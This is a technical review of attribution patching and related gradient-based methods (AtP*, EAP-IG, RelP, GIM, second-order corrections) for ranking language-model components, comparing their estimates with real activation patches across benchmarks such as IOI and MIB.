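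Nanda's edge estimates on the IOI task recovered several of the connections in the hand-made map. For example, S-inhibition head 8.6 received its largest inputs through its values, from two induction heads and a duplicate-token head, and affected the name movers through their queries. Nanda expects the linear approximation to be more plausible for edges than for whole components, since patching an edge is a smaller change.

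### What the ranking means

Attribution patching ranks components by estimates of what *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) calls their isolated effects. A component's isolated effect is the change in the score when the experimenter patches only that component and lets the rest of the model respond. Each estimate is specific to one score and one replacement value, and it relies on the slope at the run where the experimenter took the gradient. This is the normal run for noising and the contrast run for denoising, where the slopes may be quite different from those in the normal run.

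Some of these choices are easy to vary. Trying a new score takes one more backward pass, and trying a new contrast prompt with the same score takes one more forward pass. However, the score needs a non-zero gradient. Syed and colleagues point out that the method fails with KL divergence, a common measure of how far the model's output probabilities have moved from normal. The divergence is at its minimum, zero, on the normal run, so its gradient there is zero and every component gets an estimate of zero.

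The ranking applies only to the intact model. If the auditor ablates the top head, later components receive different inputs, so their activations and gradients change, and the ranking no longer shows which components would matter next. As Nanda notes, every edit requires a new set of gradients, which takes only a few more passes.

The method also doesn't rank sets of components. Estimates can be added only within a layer, where the estimate for the whole attention stage is the sum of the estimates for its heads. Patching a head in layer 7 also changes the output of a head in layer 8, so adding their two estimates counts that route twice. This would happen even in a perfectly linear model, and real models also have nonlinear interactions. Zhang and colleagues warn that even very accurate estimates of isolated effects don't show that a set of components will behave as expected when patched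 together.

Finally, the ranking can't establish whether the model has a capability, because the procedure returns a full ranking for any model and any differentiable score. An auditor could run it on GPT-2 small with questions about synthesising toxins and get a list of the top ten heads, although there is little reason to think the model can answer. Those heads would shift the log-probability of the right letter, for whatever reason.

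### How well the estimates agree with real patches

Syed and colleagues compared estimated and true edge effects in a small four-layer model that completes Python docstrings. The agreement was weak, and a straight-line fit explained only 27% of the variance (R² = 0.27). Its slope was 0.531, which they took to mean that the estimates were about twice as large as the real effects. In the worst cases they examined, the edges started at the model's token and position vectors, and the score levelled off partway along the patch.

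Even so, the estimates were good at finding circuits. Syed and colleagues ranked edges for IOI, docstrings and a third task, Greater-Than, in which GPT-2 small completes sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. They checked how well each ranking separated the edges in hand-mapped circuits from all other edges. They compared the results with those of ACDC, a slower automated search that actually patches edges and prunes the ones with little effect. Edge attribution patching did better on two of the three tasks, and one version of ACDC did better on the other. On the docstring task, running ACDC on the edges that attribution patching had kept did better than attribution patching alone.

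These tests compared results with a map made by people, which Syed and colleagues describe as imperfect. A method can match that map well without estimating effects accurately. On the IOI task, only six edges outside the map had scores beyond ±0.25, so a high score was a good sign that an edge was in the map. But edges from the induction, S-inhibition, duplicate-token and previous-token heads had scores centred on zero. Ranking by these scores may therefore favour the heads that write the answer over the heads that determine what it should be.

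How closely the gradient estimate matches a real patch also depends on the type of component. Nanda found the approximation good for head outputs in GPT-2 small and bad for the residual stream and the first MLP, where a patch changes much more of the input to later layers. In Pythia-410M, Zhang and Wang measured a median error of 4.1% for heads and 45.4% for the residual stream. For neurons, the median error was 35.2% when they took the gradient before the nonlinear function that a neuron applies to the weighted sum of its inputs, and 4.3% when they took it after. Kramár and colleagues note that this choice makes no difference to a real patch, so an auditor might as well use the value after the function.

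Gradient estimates can be very inaccurate for whole layers. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) found a correlation of 0.006 between estimated and true effects for MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large on IOI. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared estimated and true effects in models that control robots and found a rank correlation of 0.972 for GR00T N1.7 but only 0.097 for π0.5. An auditor can't assume that a method that worked on one model will work on another.

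### Why a poor estimate can give a good shortlist

Zhang and Wang used Kendall's rank correlation to measure how well the estimated rankings of attention heads matched the true ones. This correlation is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Their values ran from 0.35 to 0.72, so the estimates ordered between 68% and 86% of pairs correctly. The table lists these values with the share of the ten most important heads that also appeared in the estimated top ten, averaged over prompts.

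| Model | Task | Heads | Kendall correlation | Share of top ten found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | IOI | 144 | 0.568 | 93.2% |
| GPT-2 small | Greater-Than | 144 | 0.687 | 50.2% |
| Pythia-410M | IOI | 384 | 0.350 | 69.8% |
| Pythia-410M | Greater-Than | 384 | 0.582 | 62.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B | IOI | 208 | 0.650 | 87.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | Factual completion | 208 | 0.719 | 49.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | IOI | 1,024 | 0.409 | 86.2% |

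The highest correlation goes with the worst shortlist. Part of the explanation may be that Zhang and Wang averaged each head's scores over prompts before computing the correlations, whereas the last column compares rankings prompt by prompt. The two measures also depend on different heads. Of the 10,296 pairs of heads in GPT-2 small, 7,626 (74%) consist of two heads outside the top 20. Many of those heads have hardly any effect, and an auditor doesn't care how they are ordered. A ranking with the top 20 in perfect order and the other 124 heads shuffled at random would have a correlation of only about 0.26. Conversely, a ranking can order most pairs correctly and still be wrong about the heads that matter, since pairs within the top ten make up only 45 of the 21,528 pairs in Gemma-2-2B.

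Requiring estimates to match the true effects in size is an even stricter test, and much of that precision is unnecessary for a shortlist. If every estimate is half the true effect, the ranking is still perfect. Errors in the same direction also do less harm than random ones. In the three-component example, every true effect is smaller than its estimate. Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern in real models, where many components' errors on a prompt have the same sign. They also found that errors can be concentrated in a few components, with four accounting for 80% of the total error in their GPT-2 example.

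An auditor can also shortlist more components than they need to find. Zhang and Wang's estimates, averaged over 50 IOI prompts, placed 19 of GPT-2 small's 20 most important heads in the estimated top 20. The missing head was 4.11, a previous-token head in the hand-made map. Its true effect ranked seventh, but its estimate was 4.4 times too small and ranked 27th. Actually ablating the 27 heads with the largest estimates would have found all 20, with less than a fifth of the runs needed to test all 144. The same approach works for neurons. In Gemma-2-9B, Zhang and colleagues patched a few hundred neurons per layer, chosen mainly by the size of their estimates, and found nearly all of the ten largest effects on each prompt.

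Underestimating a component's effect is usually much worse than overestimating it. Kramár and colleagues observe that an overestimate is rarely a problem, since the auditor soon finds it by running a real patch. But the auditor will miss an underestimated component unless they happen to go far enough down the list. Head 4.11 was only seven places below the cutoff, but an important component may rank below thousands of others, because its estimate can be close to zero when attention is saturated or when its direct and indirect effects nearly cancel.

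## Important components the gradient misses: saturated attention and cancelling effects

Kramár and colleagues identified saturated attention and cancelling effects as two common reasons why attribution patching misses important components. Their version of the method, AtP\*, includes a fix for each.

### Saturated attention

To set its weights, an attention head takes the dot product of the current position's query and the key of each token it could read. After scaling, this is the token's attention logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into weights. If there are only two tokens, the weight w on the first depends on the gap g between their logits:

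w = 1 / (1 + e^(−g))

The slope of this curve is w(1 − w). With a gap of 10, the weight is 0.99995 and the slope is 0.000045. The head is saturated, so a small change in the gap barely changes the weight.

Suppose a patch replaces the query with one from the contrast prompt and moves the gap to −10. The weight on the first token falls to 0.00005, a change of almost −1. The gradient estimate of this change is 0.000045 × (−20), or −0.0009, which is about 1,100 times too small. If moving all the attention to the second token lowers the score by 2, the estimated effect on the score is −0.002.

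Kramár and colleagues' repair, the QK fix, computes the new attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for the rest of the model:

Δ̂ = Σₖ (w′ₖ − wₖ) · ∂M/∂wₖ

Here w′ₖ is the weight on token k after the patch. In the example, the repaired estimate is −2.0, which is correct if the score responds linearly to the weights.

For queries, the new weights come from combining the contrast queries with the normal keys. Keys take more work, because every later position may read a given key, and recomputing each position's weights for each key takes time that grows with the cube of the prompt length. There is a shortcut. If a patch changes only token t's logit, by δ, then

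ln(w′ₜ / (1 − w′ₜ)) = ln(wₜ / (1 − wₜ)) + δ

and the weights on the other tokens keep their proportions to one another. One number per key and position therefore gives the whole set of new weights. With this shortcut, the QK fix for all queries and keys takes less computation than two forward passes.

The fix corrects the estimates for queries and keys but not for earlier components that act through them. In the IOI circuit, for example, the S-inhibition heads work by changing the queries of the name movers. The gradient for an S-inhibition head's output passes back through the name movers' softmax, so it will be too small if the name movers are saturated. An auditor who ranks only whole heads could miss such a head. It is safer to rank queries and keys as separate components, then look for earlier heads that affect the important ones.

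### Cancelling effects

Suppose a patch raises the score by 3.0 directly, and the gradient estimates that it also lowers the score by 2.9 through a later layer, for a total of 0.1. If the indirect effect is really −2.32, the true total is 0.68, almost seven times the estimate. The 0.58 error in the indirect effect would hardly matter for a component with a total effect of 3, but here it can push the component far down the ranking. Because backpropagation adds the routes together, the final estimate doesn't show that two large effects nearly cancelled.

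AtP\* reduces this problem with a method called GradDrop. It runs a separate backward pass for each of the model's L layers, and in each pass it sets the gradient through that layer's output to zero. This removes every route through that layer and keeps the others. GradDrop then adds up the absolute values of the L estimates and divides by L − 1. (It doesn't divide by L because dropping the component's own layer always gives zero.)

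Suppose the component is in layer 10 of a 24-layer model and its whole indirect effect goes through layer 20.

| Layer dropped | Number of passes | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0 |
| 20 | 1 | 3.0 |
| Any other | 22 | 0.1 |

The combined estimate is (3.0 + 22 × 0.1) / 23, or 0.23. That is only a third of the true effect, but it is more than twice the original estimate and may be enough to get the component onto the shortlist. The improvement is smaller in deeper models because more of the passes leave the cancellation in place. With 96 layers, the same component's estimate would be 0.13. An auditor could instead use the largest of the separate estimates for each component, though this would produce more false alarms.

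Kramár and colleagues checked whether cancellation explained the misses by dividing a neuron's direct effect by its total effect. A ratio well above 1 means indirect effects cancel most of the direct one. Among neurons in Pythia-12B with any direct effect, the median ratio was 0.77. The three worst misses that GradDrop corrected had ratios of 5.35, 12.2 and 0. The first two fit the explanation well. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect routes.

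### How much the repairs help

The 2024 AtP\* study tested four Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. Its components were either neurons or the queries, keys, values and outputs of attention heads, each at a single token position. The score was the log-probability of the correct next token. Some tests used a single pair of prompts, such as a question about Barcelona's country paired with one about Beijing, or two unrelated passages of text. Others averaged over 120 IOI pairs or 100 pairs that tested the choice between "a" and "an".

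The researchers measured how many forward passes each method needed to find the K most important components. After a method produced its estimates, they patched components for real, from the largest estimate down, until they had found all K. They compared attribution patching with several methods that use only real patches, including patching random subsets and patching large blocks before splitting up the promising ones. Plain attribution patching needed fewer passes than any of these, and AtP\* needed fewer still. AtP\* was only somewhat less effective on the unrelated passages, where the contrast prompt did not isolate any particular behaviour.

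Most of the improvement for attention components came from the QK fix. On single prompt pairs, GradDrop found a few neurons that would otherwise have been missed, but when there were none to find, its extra passes added compute without improving the results. It also helped less when the researchers averaged over many prompts, because a component's effects may cancel on one prompt but not on the next. They therefore recommend the full AtP\* for a single pair of prompts. For a larger set, they recommend the QK fix alone for attention components and plain attribution patching for neurons.

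The full AtP\* method takes more computation in deeper models because GradDrop adds one backward pass per layer for each prompt, which makes 32 in Llama-3.1-8B. With 200 prompts, AtP\* takes up to the equivalent of 14,000 forward passes, compared with 800 for plain attribution patching and at most 1,200 with the QK fix alone. Patching every head would still take far more.

These results are more encouraging for noising than for denoising. On IOI, AtP\* ranked components notably worse when Kramár and colleagues patched normal values into the contrast run (denoising), and they had no satisfactory explanation for this. They also tested only whether the estimates ranked components correctly, not whether the sizes of the estimates were accurate.

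### Putting a limit on what is still missing

AtP\* can still miss important components, so Kramár and colleagues added a diagnostic that bounds how large the remaining misses could be. It sets aside the components with the largest estimates (1,024 in their examples) and patches random subsets of the rest, including each component with a small probability, such as 1%. For each component, the diagnostic takes the average effect of the subsets that include it and subtracts the average effect of those that don't. If effects add up, the other components' contributions cancel out on average, and the difference is an unbiased estimate of the component's own effect.

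A statistical test then turns these differences into a bound. The bound is the smallest threshold θ for which the data rule out any remaining component having an effect of θ or more. The researchers computed it at confidence levels of 90%, 99% and 99.9%. More runs make it tighter. In one of their examples, the bound fell to the size of the largest real miss fairly early. In another, where there was no large miss, it kept falling.

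The diagnostic saves the most runs when there are many prompts, because each run can use a different one. Patching 1,024 components individually takes 1,024 runs for every prompt pair. But the bound relies on effects roughly adding up. If components interact in pairs, the estimate for a component is off by p times the sum of its interactions with all the others. With p at 1% and interactions totalling 5, the error is 0.05. The bound also applies only to components patched alone, on prompts like those in the test. Two components that can substitute for each other may both have effects close to zero and easily pass the test, even if patching them together would remove the capability.

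### Averaging the gradient along the patch

The QK fix works because researchers know the formula for the softmax. A more general approach to flat gradients is to measure the slope at several points between the normal activation a and its replacement a + d. Calculus gives an exact formula for the effect of a patch:

Δ = ∫₀¹ ∇M(a + αd) · d dα

Integrated gradients, originally a method for finding which parts of an input matter, approximates this integral by averaging the gradient at a few values of α. In the two-token example, the gap goes from 10 to −10. The slopes at gaps of 10, 6, 2, −2 and −6 average 0.043, and multiplying that by the change in the gap, −20, gives an estimated change in weight of −0.86. The true change is almost −1, while the estimate from the single gradient at a gap of 10 was −0.0009.

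Following each component along its own path would take five forward and backward passes, which is more computation than one real patch. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) avoids this with EAP-IG, which adds integrated gradients to edge attribution patching (EAP). EAP-IG blends the token vectors of the two prompts in different proportions, runs the whole model on each blend, and averages the gradients. Five blends are enough for all edges. The method also works with KL divergence, whose gradient is zero on the normal run but not on the blends.

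However, blending the inputs changes every component at once, so the result no longer estimates the effect of patching one of them. Suppose heads A and B each output 1 on the normal prompt and 0 on the contrast prompt, and either one is enough for the right answer. The score is A + B − AB. Patching one head alone has no effect, and the ordinary gradient correctly gives zero. But both outputs fall together as the input changes, so with many blends, EAP-IG would give each head −0.5. That is wrong for either head alone, but the two values add up to −1, the effect of patching both.

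Hanna and colleagues tested their method on six tasks in GPT-2 small by building circuits from the highest-scoring edges. A circuit is faithful if the model still behaves normally when all edges outside it carry contrast values. Circuits from EAP-IG were at least as faithful as those from EAP, and sometimes far more so. On subject–verb agreement, the EAP circuits were completely unfaithful until they had 1,000 edges, partly because EAP gave a low score to the crucial edge from the input to the first MLP. On IOI, both methods levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6, while circuits built from real patches passed 0.8.

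EAP-IG found better circuits than EAP, but its estimates of the effects of real patches were not consistently better. Its errors were not reliably smaller than EAP's. Its scores had a higher linear correlation with the true effects, above 0.8 on every task, but it ranked the full set of edges less accurately. Its ranking agreed better with real patching only among the top 50 or so edges.

A simpler method averages the gradients from just the normal and contrast runs. It did about as well as EAP-IG on every task except subject–verb agreement, but it would not help in the two-token example, where the gradient is equally small in both runs.

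*EAP-GP* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) argues that EAP-IG also wastes some of its steps in flat regions. For one IOI edge, the gradient was close to zero in the first and last fifths of the straight path. EAP-GP uses a different path, moving at each step in the direction that brings the model's output closest to its output on the contrast prompt. When 2.5% of GPT-2 small's edges were kept on IOI, faithfulness was 80.1% with EAP-GP, compared with 62.4% for EAP-IG and 56.9% for EAP. The gain was small on tasks where the older methods already did well, such as Greater-Than, where faithfulness rose from 97.6% with EAP-IG to 99.8%.

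A flat region should add nothing to the integral, because the score doesn't change there. The only problem is that a method with five steps has few to waste on it. EAP-GP also multiplies its average gradient by the straight-line change in activation, even though its path may bend, so the product may not equal the effect of any patch. It may still be useful for choosing edges, which is what Zhang, Dong and colleagues tested.

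### Changing the backward pass

Another approach, relevance patching (RelP), keeps a single backward pass but changes the rules for computing it. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues multiply the change in activation by a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older explanation method, instead of by the gradient. The new rules replace several local slopes with simpler ones.

One RelP rule covers the function that a neuron applies to its input. In GPT-2 this is GELU, which multiplies an input x by a factor Φ(x) between 0 and 1. At x = 1, the output is 0.84 and the slope is 1.08. If a patch moves x to 0, the gradient predicts a change of −1.08, but the true change is −0.84. RelP treats Φ(x) as a constant, which makes the slope 0.84, so it predicts the change exactly. The rule is only an approximation when a patch moves x to a value other than 0.

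RelP also holds constant the factor that rescales the residual stream, which can improve its estimates. For example, suppose a patch replaces the vector (1, 0) with (0, 1). Both have length 1, so rescaling to length 1 leaves them unchanged. The gradient at (1, 0) predicts a result of (1, 1), while holding the factor constant gives the correct result, (0, 1). Kramár and colleagues concluded from the geometry that holding the factor constant usually helps when a patch turns the stream by more than 60 degrees, and often hurts when the patch is small. This may help explain why RelP improved estimates most for the residual stream and MLP outputs, and less for attention.

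Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested how closely RelP's estimates match the effects of real patches, using 100 IOI prompt pairs in eight models. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, RelP's estimates had a correlation of 0.956 with the true effects, while attribution patching's had almost none. On subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70M, circuits of SAE features chosen with RelP were about as faithful as those chosen with ten-step integrated gradients.

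RelP holds the attention weights constant, so a component gets no credit for changing where a later head attends, which is how the S-inhibition heads affect the name movers. This is a serious weakness for some audits, because a component that hides an answer by steering attention away from it could get a low score.

Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, keep the route through the attention weights but change its gradient. They are concerned with a different kind of flatness from the saturated head. Suppose three tokens have attention logits of 5, 5 and 0, and the first two supply the same useful information. Lowering the first logit to 0 moves its weight to the second token, and the head's output falls by only 0.003. Lowering both reduces it by 0.33. The researchers call this attention self-repair.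 They derive the gradient for token j's logit as

∂z/∂aⱼ = wⱼ Σₖ wₖ (gⱼ − gₖ)

where z is the output logit, aⱼ is the attention logit, and gₖ is the slope of z with respect to the weight on token k. The gradient is close to zero if every token with substantial weight has the same g. In the models they tested, they found between 65 and 1,200 cases per input on average.

Their method, Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), makes three changes to the backward pass:

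- It recomputes the softmax with the attention logits divided by 2. The weights become more even, so tokens with different information count for more and the gradient no longer vanishes.
- It holds the rescaling factor constant, as RelP does.
- It halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two quantities that may depend on the same component, such as a query and a key. If a component supplies 3, the query is 4 × 3 and the key is 5 × 3, then their product is 180. Removing the component lowers the product by 180, but the ordinary gradient predicts 360.

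The halving is wrong for a component that feeds only the query, where the ordinary gradient correctly predicts 180 and GIM predicts 90. Edin and colleagues acknowledge that the correction is crude. They point out that whether to use GIM's softmax rule depends on the question. If a patch changes only one attention logit, its effect is near zero, as the gradient correctly predicts. GIM instead assumes that a patch changes all the interacting logits together.

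### Faithful circuits and accurate effects are different targets

These methods estimate different things, so they can't all be judged by the same test. The table gives the approximate compute each method needs for one prompt pair, counting a backward pass as two forward passes.

| Method | Cost in forward passes | What the score is meant to capture |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 4 | The effect of patching one component or edge |
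| AtP\* | Up to 6, plus 2 per layer | The same, with fewer misses |
| RelP | 4 | The same, with changed slopes |
| EAP-IG, five steps | 16 | Which edges make a faithful circuit |
| EAP-GP, five steps | 74, judging by its running time | Which edges make a faithful circuit |
| GIM | Slightly over 4 | The effect of patching interacting parts together |

The MIB benchmark, from Mueller and colleagues, tests circuits. It covers IOI, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions and school science, using models from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1-8B. A ranking method supplies circuits of several sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them. For each circuit C, MIB replaces everything outside it with contrast values and computes

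f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where m is the logit difference, N is the full model and ∅ is the model with every component patched. A circuit with f = 1 has the same logit difference as the full model.

MIB then combines the results across sizes in two ways. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve of f, so higher is better. The circuit–model distance (CMD) is the area between that curve and 1, so lower is better. Neither shows whether the score for any single edge is accurate.

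Edin and colleagues' CPR results show how much this matters. One method they compared actually patches each edge, so it has no estimation error for single edges.

| Ranking method | IOI, GPT-2 small | IOI, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| EAP | 1.20 | 0.26 | 0.85 |
| EAP-IG | 1.85 | 1.63 | 1.16 |
| GIM | 2.24 | 2.02 | 2.47 |
| Real patch of each edge | 2.30 | 1.21 | 0.85 |

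In GPT-2 small, real patches gave the best circuits. In Qwen-2.5 they did worse than EAP-IG and GIM, and on multiple choice they did no better than EAP. This is probably because the circuits were tested by patching thousands of edges together, whereas each edge was scored by patching it with all the others intact. An edge that has a substitute looks unimportant when patched alone, but the circuit fails if the edge and its substitute are both missing.

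GIM had the highest average CPR across all the tasks and models, 2.13, compared with 1.56 for EAP-IG and 0.93 for EAP. On CMD, it did about as well as EAP-IG. A CPR above 1 means that many of the circuits had a larger logit difference than the full model, which can happen when they leave out components that push against the right answer. CMD counts this as an error. Edin and colleagues suggest that GIM's advantage on CPR may come from separating helpful edges from harmful ones more accurately. If so, an auditor looking for suppressed knowledge would do well to check the edges with the most negative GIM scores for suppressors.

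*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), the report on a competition that used MIB, describes two strategies as particularly effective for finding circuits: combining several rankings, and filtering out components whose contributions were unstable.

An auditor who plans to ablate the top candidates one at a time needs accurate estimates of each component's individual effect, so a high MIB score alone doesn't justify choosing a method. Attribution patching with the QK fix is the better-tested choice for attention components, and RelP is promising for whole MLPs and the residual stream. GIM and EAP-IG are more useful for finding components that could matter as part of a group. Some of those components will have no effect when ablated alone, but the auditor shouldn't discard them for that reason.

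## Curvature in the rest of the network: detecting and correcting bad estimates

The QK fix, RelP and GIM each change the gradient at steps known to cause errors, such as the softmax. Zhang and Wang instead studied the error of attribution patching without assuming where it arises. They found most of the error comes from the part of the network after the patched component, and used second derivatives to detect and correct it.

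### The error of a gradient estimate

Second derivatives measure how fast the slope of the score changes along a patch. If a component's activation a has n coordinates, its second derivatives form an n × n table, the Hessian H. Taylor's theorem splits the true effect of a patch into three parts:

Δ = ∇M(a) · d + ½ dᵀHd + r

The first part is the attribution-patching estimate, Δ̂. The second is the curvature term, ½ dᵀHd, where d is the change and H is the Hessian. The remainder, r, exists because the Hessian also changes along the patch. The error of the estimate, Δ − Δ̂, is therefore ½ dᵀHd + r. Larger patches are harder to estimate because doubling the length of d doubles the estimate but quadruples the curvature term and raises the upper limit on the remainder eightfold.

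Zhang and Wang's reliability score compares the curvature term with the estimate:

R = |dᵀHd| / (2|Δ̂|)

Despite the name, a high score means the estimate is unreliable. If the remainder is small, R is roughly the error as a fraction of the estimate, so a score of 0.1 suggests an error of about 10%.

The table applies these formulas to the earlier example with components A, B and C, where the score is the log-probability of the right answer.

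| Component | Estimate | Curvature term | Sum of the two | True effect | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.358 | −0.472 | −0.830 | −1.186 | 1.32 |
| B | −0.179 | −0.118 | −0.297 | −0.347 | 0.66 |
| C | +0.119 | −0.052 | +0.067 | +0.078 | 0.44 |

Adding the curvature term improves all three estimates, and R correctly ranks A as the least reliable. But A's corrected value is still 30% too small because of the remainder.

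All the curvature in this example comes from the last step, where the model turns the logit difference into a log-probability. Zhang and Wang found something similar in real models. The curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times larger than the local curvature, which comes from the patched component's own nonlinear function, and the two had almost no correlation. An auditor therefore can't tell which estimates are bad by examining the components one at a time.

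*The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues, 2026) derives a formula that helps explain this. The paper studies steering, which adds a vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour, and splits the resulting curvature into two terms. The first is the curvature of the loss with respect to the logits, carried back to the activation through the later layers that turn it into logits. The second is the curvature of those later layers themselves. Both terms depend on what happens after the activation, and the paper reports that the first usually dominates.

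If curvature builds up in later layers, it should matter less for components near the output. Zhang and Wang estimated how fast the Hessian changed along each patch and found that the median rate in GPT-2 small fell from 0.065 in the first layer to 0.0001 in the last. Gemma-2-2B had no such trend, so an auditor can't check only the estimates for early layers and assume those for late layers are accurate.

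The curvature term can also be much larger than the gradient term. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) ablated each of the six layers of Pythia-70M by replacing its output with an average. Attribution patching's predictions had a correlation of only 0.05 with the measured effects. Averaging the gradient at 32 points along each layer's own path raised the correlation to 0.98. McCann attributes the poor predictions to training, which brings the loss close to a minimum, where the gradient is small and the curvature term dominates. For example, if a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.9999, the log-probability has almost no room to rise and its slope is close to zero, yet an ablation can still lower it by several units. The test covered only six components and about a thousand tokens of text.

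### Adding second derivatives

For a head with 128 outputs, the full Hessian has 16,384 entries. Zhang and Wang avoid writing it out by computing only the product Hd, known as a Hessian-vector product:

1. Run backpropagation to get the gradient, and keep a record of the calculation.
2. Take the dot product of the gradient and d, which gives the usual estimate.
3. Run backpropagation again, starting from that estimate and holding d fixed. The result shows how the estimate would change if the activation changed, which is Hd.
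4. Take the dot product of Hd and d, halve it, and add it to the estimate.

Adding a curvature term works well for moderate patches but can fail badly for large ones. Suppose the score is M(x) = 1 − exp(−3x) and a patch moves x from 0 to 1. The true change is 0.950. The slope at 0 is 3, so the first-order estimate is 3, about three times too large. The second derivative there is −9, so the curvature term is −4.5 and the corrected estimate is −1.5. The correction makes the error slightly larger and gives the effect the wrong sign.

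The multi-step version divides the patch into K equal pieces and recomputes the gradient and curvature at the start of each. With five pieces of length 0.2, a piece that starts at x contributes

(3 × 0.2 − ½ × 9 × 0.2²) exp(−3x) = 0.42 exp(−3x)

The five contributions are 0.420, 0.231, 0.127, 0.069 and 0.038, for a total of 0.885. Ten steps give 0.935. Doubling the number of steps cuts the error to about a quarter, which matches the rate Zhang and Wang derive.

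Researchers who prune neural networks, removing weights to make them smaller, met the same problem in the early 1990s. They used second derivatives to predict how much removing a weight would raise the loss. *Sparsity in Deep Learning* (2021), a review of pruning, explains that this prediction assumes a small change and a constant Hessian. One remedy was to recompute the Hessian along the way, as the multi-step correction does.

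Saturated attention shows why a bad estimate is easier to detect than to correct. In the earlier two-token example, the gradient predicts a change of −0.0009 in an attention weight that actually changes by almost −1. The curvature term is ten times larger than the gradient's prediction, so R is 10 and the auditor has a clear warning. But the corrected estimate is only −0.01. Using five steps gives −0.86, because some of them land where the softmax is steep. An auditor who ranked components by the one-step correction would still put this component near the bottom.

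### How much the correction helps

Zhang and Wang tested the corrections on attention heads, using the log-probability of the correct token as the score. Their main measure is the mean absolute error of the estimates for the five heads with the largest true effects on a prompt, divided by the range of true effects. The table gives this error as a percentage for some of their 14 combinations of model and task. For integrated gradients, they averaged the gradient at ten points along each head's own path.

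| Model | Task | Attribution patching | One step | Five steps | Integrated gradients | GIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | IOI | 19.78 | 8.42 | 3.54 | – | 30.56 |
| GPT-2 small | IOI | 18.07 | 12.00 | 2.97 | 3.30 | 54.71 |
| Pythia-410M | IOI | 22.34 | 47.48 | 18.03 | 17.26 | 34.07 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Greater-Than | 19.51 | 7.75 | 6.51 | – | 21.17 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Factual recall | 53.19 | 50.50 | 48.69 | – | 71.35 |
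| Gemma-2-9B | Factual recall | 60.82 | 56.97 | 56.93 | – | 89.50 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Factual recall | 51.71 | 43.16 | 40.66 | 40.57 | 77.68 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Factual recall | 41.57 | 35.79 | 32.06 | 31.95 | 63.25 |

On IOI in Llama-3.1-8B, five steps removed more than four-fifths of the error. In Pythia-410M, a single step made the error more than twice as large, as in the example with M(x). Taking several steps reversed that increase, but even five left most of the original error. An auditor doesn't know in advance which case applies, but a large disagreement between the one-step and five-step estimates would be a warning that neither is safe to use.

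The correction helps some components more than others. In Pythia-410M, one step cut the median error by about two-thirds, to 11.7% for neurons before the nonlinear function and 13.6% for the residual stream. The error for neurons after the function was already small and barely changed. SAE features in GPT-2 small also hardly needed correcting, because the uncorrected estimates at the two layers tested correlated with the true effects at 0.9996 or higher.

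The error of attribution patching also depends on the replacement value. For heads in Gemma-2-2B, the median error was 7.4% when activations were replaced with those from a contrast prompt and 18.3% when they were replaced with zeros. One correction step reduced these errors to 0.8% and 3.8%.

#### Factual recall

Audits of dangerous knowledge are probably more like factual recall than IOI, so the factual recall results are the most worrying. After five steps, the error for the most important heads was still about 49% in Llama-3.1-8B and 57% in Gemma-2-9B.

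Across all heads in Qwen2.5-1.5B on factual prompts, one step reduced the median error from 5.4% to 0.5%. But for the five most important heads on each prompt, it reduced the error only from 41.6% to 35.8%. An auditor who saw only the median for all heads could conclude that the estimates were almost exact, even though they were poor for the heads that mattered most.

It is unclear from Zhang and Wang's results why these errors persist. With enough points along a component's own path, integrated gradients must converge to the true effect. But in Gemma-2-2B, ten points left an error of 40.57%, and five second-order steps left 40.66%. It is odd that two different approximations are so close to each other when both are so far from the real patch. The score may change abruptly between the sampled points, or the estimates and the real patches may differ for a reason unrelated to curvature.

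These errors change which heads make the shortlist. On a factual prompt in Llama-3.1-8B, attribution patching's top ten contained, on average, only 40% of the ten most important heads, compared with 86% on IOI. A low estimate, corrected or not, is poor evidence that a head is unimportant, so an auditor looking for knowledge of toxins should test many more heads than they expect to matter, or actually patch every head if the model is small enough.

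Factual recall may not be typical of other tasks. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) compared estimates with real patches for the heads of Llama-3.1-70B on a pattern-completion task, and the top 20 heads from each method overlapped by 95%. But in the robot model π0.5, *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* found that attribution patching predicted a large positive effect for one type of change to the instructions when the real effect was negative. An auditor should check some of the estimates on the model and task under audit before relying on a ranking.

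#### Comparison with other methods

Multi-step correction and integrated gradients were about equally accurate for the same number of backward passes. Zhang and Wang found no significant difference on seven of nine tasks, and multi-step correction did better on the other two. The example with M(x) also suggests that second derivatives have no general advantage. Five second-order steps use ten backward passes and give 0.885, while ten gradients at the midpoints of ten equal pieces give 0.947, closer to the true 0.950.

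GIM was usually less accurate than attribution patching on this measure. This is not surprising, because Edin and colleagues designed GIM to find faithful circuits.

The main comparison leaves out AtP\* and RelP, which Zhang and Wang say work at a different granularity. They did test AtP\* on 20 prompts in Pythia-410M, where the error for heads was 4.4% with attribution patching, 2.9% with AtP\* and 1.0% with one second-order step. This is weak evidence against AtP\*, because they had to write their own version and their description of GradDrop doesn't match the original, which drops one layer at a time.

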